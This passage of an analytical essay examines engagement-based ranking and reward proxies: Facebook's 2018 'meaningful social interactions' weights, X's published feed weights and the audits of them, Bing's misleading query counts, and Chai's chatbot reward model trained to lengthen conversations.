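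Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly gave a different reason. Fortune (2018) reported that he told product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and help people have "more meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he expected time on Facebook to fall. Mosseri, who ran News Feed at the time, promised in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) to put friends and family ahead of publishers and to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

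The two reasons are compatible. In an internal training video, one employee said people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

### How the score worked

The team had little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes an internal note from December 2017 on how they did it. Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback got people to post again. That was the company's problem, but it isn't quite what "meaningful" suggests.

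The note gives these weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. A photo or video also made a message or reshare significant. (Hagey and Horwitz give 5 points for replying to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP, so the sources disagree about events.)

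Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

To rank a feed, Facebook needed a score before anyone had reacted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reconstructs the method from the leaked documents and Facebook's public descriptions. For each user and post, a machine-learning model predicted the probability of each kind of interaction, and the score was roughly

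closeness × [1·P(like) + 5·P(reaction) + 30·P(significant comment) + ...]

Suppose a friend shares two posts. These probabilities are invented:

| Post | P(like) | P(reaction) | P(significant comment) | Score before closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a new baby | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| Article about gun control | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.1 |

The article ranks higher, although the user is much more likely to respond to the photo. The article would get the same score whether the likely comment was a thoughtful reply or an insult, because the formula counts both as significant comments. A model that predicts comments accurately will learn that arguments produce them, even if no one designed it to look for arguments.

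The closeness term was supposed to favour friends. The Knight essay points out that the prediction model could already learn whether a user preferred friends to brands, so a separate term only makes sense as a deliberate bias towards friends. Its designers were apparently willing to lose some engagement in the short term for long-term satisfaction that the algorithm couldn't measure.

The score probably favored friends too little. If a friend's interaction kept its full value, a friend's "love" reaction earned 5 points, while a five-word insult from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9. Facebook's survey had found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Yet the type could change the points by a factor of 30, while being a friend rather than a stranger changed them by a factor of only about three. Many people in the survey also put a low value on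 having their posts reshared, but a reshare with a few words added earned the maximum.

### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked on several of the company's main measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed a slower fall in comments and, mostly, more people using Facebook each day. People spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, although Metz cites a finding in a later internal note that people were spending more time looking at their News Feeds.

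The benefits were uneven and didn't last. By April 2018 the new ranking was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it added back more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users had already said that their feeds had got worse. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, quotes an employee who had warned that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague who replied that it was possible.

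Later internal studies supported the warning. In November 2018 a researcher found that links to the news and entertainment site BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond that site. This was a correlation, and heated topics could have attracted both the clicks and the hostile comments. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content. Other researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

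A part of the algorithm called "downstream MSI" also favored reshares. It ranked a post higher in a user's feed if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Such chains lead away from the original author's friends, so downstream MSI worked against the closeness multiplier.

Facebook could also demote a post that its systems judged harmful by halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. Halving a score of a billion still left the post at the top of the feed. Halving a score works only if the harmful post was scoring about as much as competing posts.

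### How publishers and parties adapted

In the autumn of 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook to complain that MSI rewarded divisive posts. His main example was the BuzzFeed article "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising it or arguing about race. If all the comments were significant and came from strangers, they would have earned 144,000 points, the same as 144,000 likes from friends. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals and self-care reached few people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

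He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously anyway, and it matches what political parties told the company.

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had shifted from 50% negative posts to 80%, and that the team blamed the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and it changes what people write as well as which posts others see.

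Public data from Poland support only part of this account. In a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), the social media analytics firm Sotrender found that negative posts were more likely to get many shares after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seemed to have turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Sotrender looked only at official pages, and much of the fighting happened elsewhere. Still, the evidence that Facebook's ranking rewarded negative posts is stronger than the evidence that it made Polish parties write more of them.

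### The angry reaction goes to zero

Facebook changed the points for emoji reactions several times. Merrill and Oremus give the following values, in likes:

| Period | Angry reaction | "Love" reaction |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Metz and the report in Stars and Stripes put the last change around October 1, 2020.

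The angry face was an especially poor proxy because people also used it to show that they disliked a post. Zuckerberg had once recommended this in a public reply to a user, at a time when an angry reaction would bring that user more similar posts. Other emojis were flawed proxies too. An employee wrote in 2019 that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

Staff proposed lower values for some reactions in July 2019, but Facebook rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. The main objection was to treating emotions differently at all. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another argued that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. That concern is reasonable, but weighting reactions equally is also a judgement about anger, because it values an angry reaction as much as a love reaction.

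Facebook tried other fixes in the meantime. From April 2019 it had a way to demote posts with an unusually high share of angry reactions, though the documents don't show how well this worked. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists internal documents on removing engagement bait and bullying from the MSI metric, and on using a predicted probability of anger to limit the effect of angry reactions.

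Facebook decided on the angry reaction's weight in 2020, after research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. The final options were 0 and 0.5, and the team asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Until then, a comment containing only a full stop had added as much to the score as 15 likes.

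Facebook's data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook didn't change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off after all. That may be right, but the published extracts don't include the sizes of these effects, and Facebook changed other weights in the same round.

Angry reactions were rare enough that removing their weight could easily have left overall activity unchanged. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 2.1 billion points, compared with 55 billion for "love" and 63 billion for likes. The change could still matter a great deal for the few posts where angry reactions were concentrated, which were disproportionately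 likely to be harmful.

Facebook was more reluctant to give up comments and reshares. Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for political and health posts lowered the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other topics. According to her notes from a meeting that April, Zuckerberg was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then, Facebook was judging changes to MSI by their effect on MSI. A change that works by reducing angry comments and shares will almost always lower a score that counts them, so it looks like a loss even if users are better off.

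### Facebook's defence

Facebook disputed the reporting more than the documents. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's vice president of global affairs, accused the Journal of cherry-picking quotations and argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweigh their benefits. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change", since earlier rankings had also counted likes, comments and shares. She added that Facebook had run three tests of MSI, at various strengths, before launch.

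Facebook's internal memo *Our Position on Polarization and Elections* defended the change to staff in more detail, arguing that research on well-being had driven it and that people who see more of their friends and family will inevitably see more of a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It added that polarization in the United States began decades before social media, and that polarization had fallen in some countries where social media is popular.

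The argument about polarization is strong, but Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim. They had found that the ranking favoured divisive and false posts, which can be true even if Facebook is a minor cause of national divisions. The memo also cites a low rate of hate speech, about 0.05%, but most angry arguments and misleading articles aren't hate speech.

Experiments during the 2020 US election support Facebook's position on users' political attitudes. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that three-month changes to the algorithms greatly altered what consenting users saw but didn't noticeably affect those attitudes. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* includes the researchers' caution that three months may have been too short.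 Such experiments also can't test Peretti's complaint, because publishers and parties have little reason to write differently when the ranking changes for only some users.

Some of the press coverage did overreach. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline, "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'", suggested that Facebook had singled out anger, when all five new reactions had received five points. The objection is fair, and it also makes the case more useful to anyone designing a reward. Facebook didn't need to prefer anger to promote it. It only had to count reactions and comments without asking what people meant by them. (Techdirt also writes that only the angry reaction fell to four points in 2018. Merrill and Oremus, who worked from the documents, report that all of them did.)

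### The feed in 2025 and 2026

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, publishes a good deal about how it ranks posts but not the weights. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a simple model that picks about 500 posts from friends, groups and pages. Other models then predict what the user will do with each post, and the system sorts the posts by a relevance score. The listed predictions include whether the user will scroll past a post, skip a video or want to interact with a particular connection.

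A longer, undated account by Meta mentions more than 100 prediction models. One of the most frequently used still predicts whether a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post, by some combination of liking, commenting, sharing and spending time on it. Others predict whether the user would call the post "worth your time" in a survey, or find a news article informative. With these, Meta is at least trying to score objectives that the 2018 formula left out. A predicted angry reaction, which once earned a post five points, now lowers its ranking. Without the weights, outsiders can't tell whether a good survey answer counts for more than a long argument in the comments.

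Feeds now also include posts from accounts that users don't follow. A separate system chooses these posts. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the system's predictions help select the content people are most likely to engage with.

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed 5.2 million posts from 40 news organisations and found that reactions to them fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to non-news pages rose. Low-quality sources lost the most. When Meta reversed its approach in early 2025, reactions to news increased again, especially for low-quality sources.

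## X's published feed weights

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much more about its ranking than Meta does. In spring 2023 it released the code for its "For You" feed along with the weights. According to VentureBeat, it released rebuilt code on January 19, 2026 but withheld the weights. X published the weights again that August. Anyone can now look up how much a predicted like or reply counts, and two groups of researchers have measured which posts earlier versions of the ranking favoured.

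### The formula and its weights

For each post that might appear in a feed, a model called Phoenix predicts how likely the viewer is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions:

score = w_like·P(like) + w_reply·P(reply) + ... + w_report·P(report)

X's feed score is the kind of sum Facebook used, but it gives negative weights to actions that suggest dislike. The 2023 weights below come from PostEverywhere, a software vendor that credits them to X's repository. The August 2026 weights come from Social Media Today, which took them from a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a separate reading of the code, gives the same values for likes, replies, copied links and reports.

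| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Follow | not listed | 4 |
| Quote, or share by direct message | not listed | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| Block | not listed | −31 |
| "Not interested" | not listed | −43 |
| Mute | not listed | −59 |
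| Negative feedback | −74 | not listed |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 list also gave 10 to 12 points for opening a conversation or the author's profile and then staying or engaging. (Early accounts of that release differ on replies. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics put a reply at 27 reposts, while in the table it equals 13.5 reposts, or 27 likes.)

By August 2026, the weight of a reply had fallen from 27 times that of a like to 10 times. Copying a link now had the largest positive weight, at 40 times that of a like.

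### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

JOPR explains that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, and that the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Many people therefore were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing the two weights (234 / 0.5).

Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and the report subtracts 0.0001 × 234 = 0.023, so the two nearly cancel. For a viewer who is ten times as likely to report the post, the report term is −0.234 and the post drops far down their feed. Each score applies only to that viewer and doesn't change what other people see.

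The large ratio still matters because a post's predicted chance of being reported outweighs even a certain like once it passes about 0.21%. Actual reports may also have indirect effects, because X could use them to train the model or to moderate posts.

According to a comment in the code, X's weights account for how often people take each action. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight, as safety incidents did in the invented assistant's reward.

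Because of the same adjustment, the positive weights alone don't show which action has more influence, as with Pinterest's feed. If a viewer likes 4% of posts and copies the links of 0.1%, likes and copied links each add 0.02 to the average post's score. The 20 points for a copied link therefore don't establish Social Media Today's conclusion that the algorithm is mainly focused on driving shares.

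X has repeatedly changed its feed weights. Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, tracks the weight on "not interested" in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. It went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. Mick presents the latest change as a higher penalty. Over the whole period, however, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the "not interested" penalty fell from 86 times the weight on a like to 79 times. The weight on a report stayed at −234, so it fell from 468 times the weight on a like to about 331 times. The "not interested" penalty grew relative to the weight on a copied link, which stayed at 20. Whether X has become stricter about unwanted posts depends on which other action one compares the penalty with.

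X also adjusts the scores after adding them up. JOPR describes several such steps in the August code:

- An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and no later post falls below 25%.
- Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.
- If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, it ranks below every post whose score isn't negative.
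- One little-seen post by a small account can move up to around 15th or 16th place.

Another weight in the sum couldn't keep one author from taking up too much of the feed, because Phoenix scores each post independently of the others, and whether an author appears too often depends on the whole list.

### What the code leaves out

Elon Musk, X's owner, called the January 2026 release a victory for transparency. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X is the only major social network to publish parts of its recommendation code, but that researchers can't learn much from it about how X works. The 2023 release met similar criticism, with one critic calling it "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

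A Knight First Amendment Institute analysis of the 2023 code identifies three things outsiders need instead. The first is how the operator has configured the algorithm, including which signals it uses and how it defines engagement, which a company can publish without any code. The second is the trained models, which companies usually can't release for privacy reasons. The third is how users and the algorithm change each other over time, which only experiments and long observation can show.

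The August 2026 weights supply a good part of the first item but neither of the other two. A weight of 5 on replies means little to someone who can't tell which posts the model expects a given viewer to reply to. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues that the 2026 code is less transparent than it first appears. Earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Musk's own posts, whereas a model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, now selects the posts. If that model had learned a similar preference from its training data, the code would not show it.

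The Knight analysis adds that Twitter under Musk had dismissed its transparency team and nearly ended outside observational research. Researchers have therefore asked volunteers to share their feeds in order to study what the ranking does.

### Engagement and what users say they want

The earlier of two such studies took place in February 2023, shortly before the first code release. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, reporting how each one made them feel, whether it attacked their political opponents, and whether they wanted to see tweets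 like it.

The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much tweets normally vary. Compared with the most recent tweets, the ranked ones expressed more anger (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and showed more hostility between political camps (0.24 SD). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt worse about the other political side after reading the ranked tweets (−0.17 SD).

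Participants barely preferred the ranked tweets to the recent ones overall (0.06 SD), and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones (−0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased time spent on the platform, so for political tweets it raised the proxy while giving people less of what they said they wanted.

One possible remedy is to rank by what people say they want. The researchers simulated this by showing each participant the ten tweets they had rated highest. The resulting feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Stated preferences are also a proxy, and optimising for them might reinforce people's existing views.

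This result is tentative because the simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. With a larger pool, the simulation might have found civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became less hostile without showing readers more tweets from their own side. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

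### Whose values the feed reflects

The second study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared people's feeds with their values. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a survey on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security, and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

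The researchers looked only at posts from accounts a participant followed, and estimated which values made these posts more likely to appear in the For You feed. They then compared that ranking of values with the participant's own using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

The posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values that the ranking favoured had a correlation of −0.150 with people's own. The engagement data suggest a reason:

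| Participants' values compared with the values in... | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranking favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but replies had almost no relation to values and, for Democrats, leaned slightly the wrong way. (Stanford HAI's summary, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), states that users engage more with content they disagree with. The figures for likes and reposts show the opposite.)

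Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement. But Epstein and colleagues, citing X's 2023 repository, say a reply was weighted up to 27 times as heavily as a like, which matches the 13.5 and 0.5 in the table of weights. At that weight, replies would have contributed about two-thirds of the total score if all the other engagement had been likes. The researchers suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike, the model learns that they reply to such posts, and the feed shows them more of those posts.

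The evidence for this loop is thin. The data on participants' behaviour cover 961 engagements by 149 people, so 6.8% would be about 65 replies. The feeds date from autumn 2024, by which time X may have changed its 2023 weights. The researchers call for a causal test. Republicans' replies were slightly aligned with their values, but the ranking still leaned slightly against those values, so replies can't be the whole explanation.

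The main finding is firmer, but the correlation is weak (−0.150). The ranking picks posts from accounts that mostly suit the user and tilts only slightly against the user's values, so the feed as a whole may still reflect them. A replication found a similar correlation for Democrats (−0.199) but a small positive one for Republicans (0.037). An earlier experiment, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), let participants choose the values they wanted in their feeds and found no correlation between the resulting order and the engagement feed's order.

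Several things could explain the gap between the parties. The ranking favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules over posts about caring and concern for others. Across X as a whole, the posts with the most engagement also expressed values closer to those of Republican participants. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2026) studied which accounts gained visibility before Twitter became X. It found that right-leaning accounts benefited, probably because they posted more agitating content and received attention from Musk, and not necessarily because of their politics.

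Neither study supports simply replacing engagement with values. Epstein told 404 Media that people could end up in "value echo chambers" (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). The simulated feeds in the 2023 audit raised much the same risk.

### How much weight an action deserves

If replies are a poor sign of what people value, a designer needs a way to decide how much they should count. *Choosing the Right Weights* offers one, based on a model with two producers, each with one post, and a user who would on reflection prefer one of the posts. The platform predicts how likely the user is to take each action on each post. Each prediction combines the post's true value, the user's general inclination to take that action, random error, and anything the producer has done to provoke the action.

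An action is value-faithful if people take it more often on the better post. It is noisy if predictions of it have large errors, which is common for actions with little data. It is robust to strategy if it is hard for producers to provoke artificially.

If producers don't manipulate anything, the weights that most often put the better post first are proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

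Here value-faithfulness is the gap between the probabilities for the two posts, and the variance is the square of the typical error. With invented numbers:

| Action | Better post | Worse post | Value-faithfulness | Typical error | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 6% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Reply | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 250 |

In this example, replies are weaker evidence than likes, because the gap between the posts in reply probability is only half the typical error, while the gap in like probability equals the typical error. The best weight on a reply is still five times the weight on a like, because the reply probabilities are all much smaller. X's ratio of ten to one is therefore not a mistake in itself.

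Now suppose that people are angrier about the worse post and the two reply probabilities swap places. Value-faithfulness becomes −0.001 and the best weight becomes −250. A change of a tenth of a percentage point in each probability has turned a reason to show a post into an equally strong reason to hide it. Epstein and colleagues' figures for replies lie close to zero, on different sides for the two parties, so a single weight for everyone may well be wrong for many users. (Their correlations compare values and aren't direct measurements of value-faithfulness.)

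Actions like tapping "not interested" show clearly what someone wants, but people rarely take them, so the model that predicts them for the formula has few examples to learn from and its predictions are noisy. Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on how they rated it because it had far more data on viewing.

In the model, when producers respond to the weights, each puts effort into provoking an action in proportion to the action's weight divided by how hard it is to provoke. Both producers make the same effort, so the order of their posts does not change and the effort is wasted. Producers are therefore better off if the platform favours actions that are hard to manipulate, while the user is unaffected.

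For any given weights, producers in this contest try hardest when predictions are moderately noisy, with the typical error in the difference between their scores about as large as the expected difference. Extra effort matters less when predictions are very accurate, because the better post wins whatever its rival does, or when they are very poor, because luck decides the winner.

The conclusion that users don't suffer from manipulation is hard to apply to real feeds because it assumes that the value of a post stays the same, as when a producer puts a misleading title on the same video. The political parties that complained to Facebook said they had changed the content of their posts. If a writer makes an article more insulting to attract replies, readers are also worse off, so protecting them becomes another reason to lower the weight on a signal that is easy to manipulate.

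The researchers also tested the approach on data about roughly 70 million links shared on Facebook. The weights that were best for users gave them more value than weights that ignored noise. They also reduced misinformation and favoured better websites, although the researchers' definition of user value included neither aim.

### What X changed about replies

X seems to have reached a similar view of replies. After the PNAS study appeared in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that angry replies had caused people to see more of the same content, and that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. He also said, according to 404 Media, that a "15x boost" in July for replies to friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but the article includes no measurements to support this.

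In the code, the boost is smaller than Bier's description suggests. JOPR found that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 if the post is original and its author and the viewer follow each other. The resulting weight is 20, four times the usual.

Rewarding replies to friends can reduce ragebait because posts compete for places in the feed. Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of replying to a stranger's provocation and a 1% chance of replying to a friend's holiday photo. Counting replies alone, the provocation used to score 0.02 × 5 × 0.75 = 0.075, where 0.75 is the reduction for strangers, and the photo scored 0.05. With the boost, the photo scores 0.20 and ranks first. X now treats replies to friends and replies to strangers as separate actions, and gives more weight to the one that is probably more value-faithful. The change helps less if a viewer has few mutual follows, since there may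 be no friend's post to rank above the provocation.

According to Mick, X added labels on November 19, 2026 for posts that manipulate people into replying, sharing or clicking, but left them switched off. Since a release in December, the system has checked the top 200 candidates for these labels whenever it builds a feed. X's description of the reply label reads, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Mick thinks X probably already excludes them, but couldn't confirm it because the last switch isn't in the public code.

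Withholding the credit only from labelled posts, rather than lowering the weight for everyone, preserves the value of ordinary conversations. It also makes manipulation harder, since a producer has to provoke replies without appearing to ask for them, though some can do that easily. A post that ends with "Agree or disagree?" is easy to recognise, but an inflammatory claim can attract hundreds of replies without requesting any. X has a separate rule for some of these posts. Once it labels a post as insulting to people, it stops showing it in the For You feeds of people who don't follow the author.

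X's classifier could also apply the label to posts that aren't bait. Someone who asks followers to recommend a doctor wants replies and probably values every one of them. If the classifier mislabels that request, the post loses its reply points, and fewer people who could answer will see it.

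## Longer sessions as a sign of success: a search engine and a chatbot

Feeds mostly score single actions, such as a reply or the seconds a viewer spends on one post. Operators of search engines and chatbots can also count how much people do in a whole visit, but more activity doesn't always mean the service is working better. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

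Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success. People who got bad results had to search again, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts now looked useful by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these short-term figures were a reliable guide, Bing should make its results worse on purpose. They compare Bing to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

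### Why the total misled

To find out what was wrong with counting queries, the team split Bing's monthly total into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an experiment the first factor carries no information, because the design fixes how many users see each version. That leaves

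queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

These two factors should move in opposite directions. People who like a search engine come back more often, so sessions per user should rise. But they also want to finish quickly, so a better engine should need fewer queries for each task. The following numbers are invented:

| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
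|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bug | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| With the bug, at first | 10 | 2.2 | 22 |
| With the bug, later | 9.5 | 2.2 | 20.9 |

The total rises by 10% at first. After users cut their visits by 5%, it is still 4.5% higher than before the bug. Visits would have to fall by about 9% for the total to return to 20.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log(sessions per user) + log(queries per session), in which both terms have a weight of +1, but the second weight should be negative.

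Changing it to −1 would cause a different problem, because a session with a single query may mean that the user found the answer immediately or gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore want fewer queries only if the user completes the task, which Bing had no good way to observe. They chose sessions per user as the key measure to increase, but would have preferred tasks per user if they could have identified tasks.

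Sessions per user is also a proxy, since someone who gives up on a search and tries again an hour later adds a session. This flaw probably matters less for a search engine than for many other products, because a disappointed user can switch to a rival in seconds.

### The overall evaluation criterion and guardrail metrics

The overall evaluation criterion, or OEC, is the measure that decides whether a change passes an experiment. It can be a single metric or a composite reward. For a property website that Microsoft ran, the OEC was revenue per user alone, and the best of six search box designs raised it by almost 10%. In HackerNoon's *An interview with Ronny Kohavi on trustworthy experiments*, Kohavi describes sessions per user as Bing's "northstar" metric and as one factor an OEC might combine with others.

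Kohavi and colleagues suggest that customers' lifetime value should usually guide the choice. An experiment lasting a few weeks can't measure lifetime value, so the team has to find short-term measures that predict it. They also warn against any criterion that a team can easily improve by doing something clearly wrong for the business. Queries per user is such a criterion, since a bug improved it.

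They accept revenue as a measure, but they want it to rise without reducing engagement measures such as sessions per user. In a test of a new advert layout, sessions per user would then be a guardrail metric, so a drop in it would block the change even if revenue rose by 30%.

How well a guardrail works depends on how precisely the team can measure it. Suppose a test finds that sessions per user fell by 1%, with a margin of error of two percentage points. A team that blocks only clear declines would launch the change, but one that launches only when it can rule out a decline of more than 1% would block it, because the true decline could be as large as 3%. The stricter rule is safer but needs much bigger tests, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many users. Running the test longer may not help. For several of Bing's key metrics, Kohavi and colleagues found that the uncertainty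 about a change's percentage effect did not shrink as an experiment went on.

### Conversation length as a training signal

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain how the company trained a reward model to prolong these conversations. They argue that a social chatbot's purpose is to be engaging and entertaining, and assume that captivated users will talk longer and come back more often.

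The training data consisted of 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot message. In the simplest version, a message counted as engaging if the user replied to it. Later versions required two more messages from the user. A small language model learned to predict this label. When a user wrote something, the main chatbot generated four replies and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score (best-of-n sampling with n = 4).

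This scheme labels the last message of every conversation a failure, whether the user said goodnight after a pleasant evening or quit out of boredom.

To measure conversation length, the company randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without the reward model and tracked them for twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions by then. Conversations grew longer as the company trained the reward model on more data. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in average length, and with 24 million examples the average conversation was about 50% longer than without the reward model.

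The paper's abstract gives a gain of up to 70%, but the largest gain in its results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The paper is evidently a draft, and one improvement is still listed as "X%".

Retention tests took longer. The company followed new users for thirty days, with at least 10,000 in each group, and compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
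|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best model would raise that to about 13%.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. A model that predicted whether users would reject a reply barely lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference probably isn't due to chance. Conversation length was therefore the weaker signal, even for a company that only wants users to come back. Combining the two signals worked best. Chai did this by requiring a reply to pass both tests, a condition that a weighted sum can't express.

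Chai also had to balance quality against cost and delay. Choosing from sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but it quadrupled the cost of generating replies. An extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. The team kept four replies as a compromise.

The experiments measured conversation length, retention and rejected replies, and the company also collected star ratings. The experiments did not measure whether users felt better or lonelier after a month, or saw less of other people. Irvine and colleagues don't describe what kinds of reply the reward model preferred.

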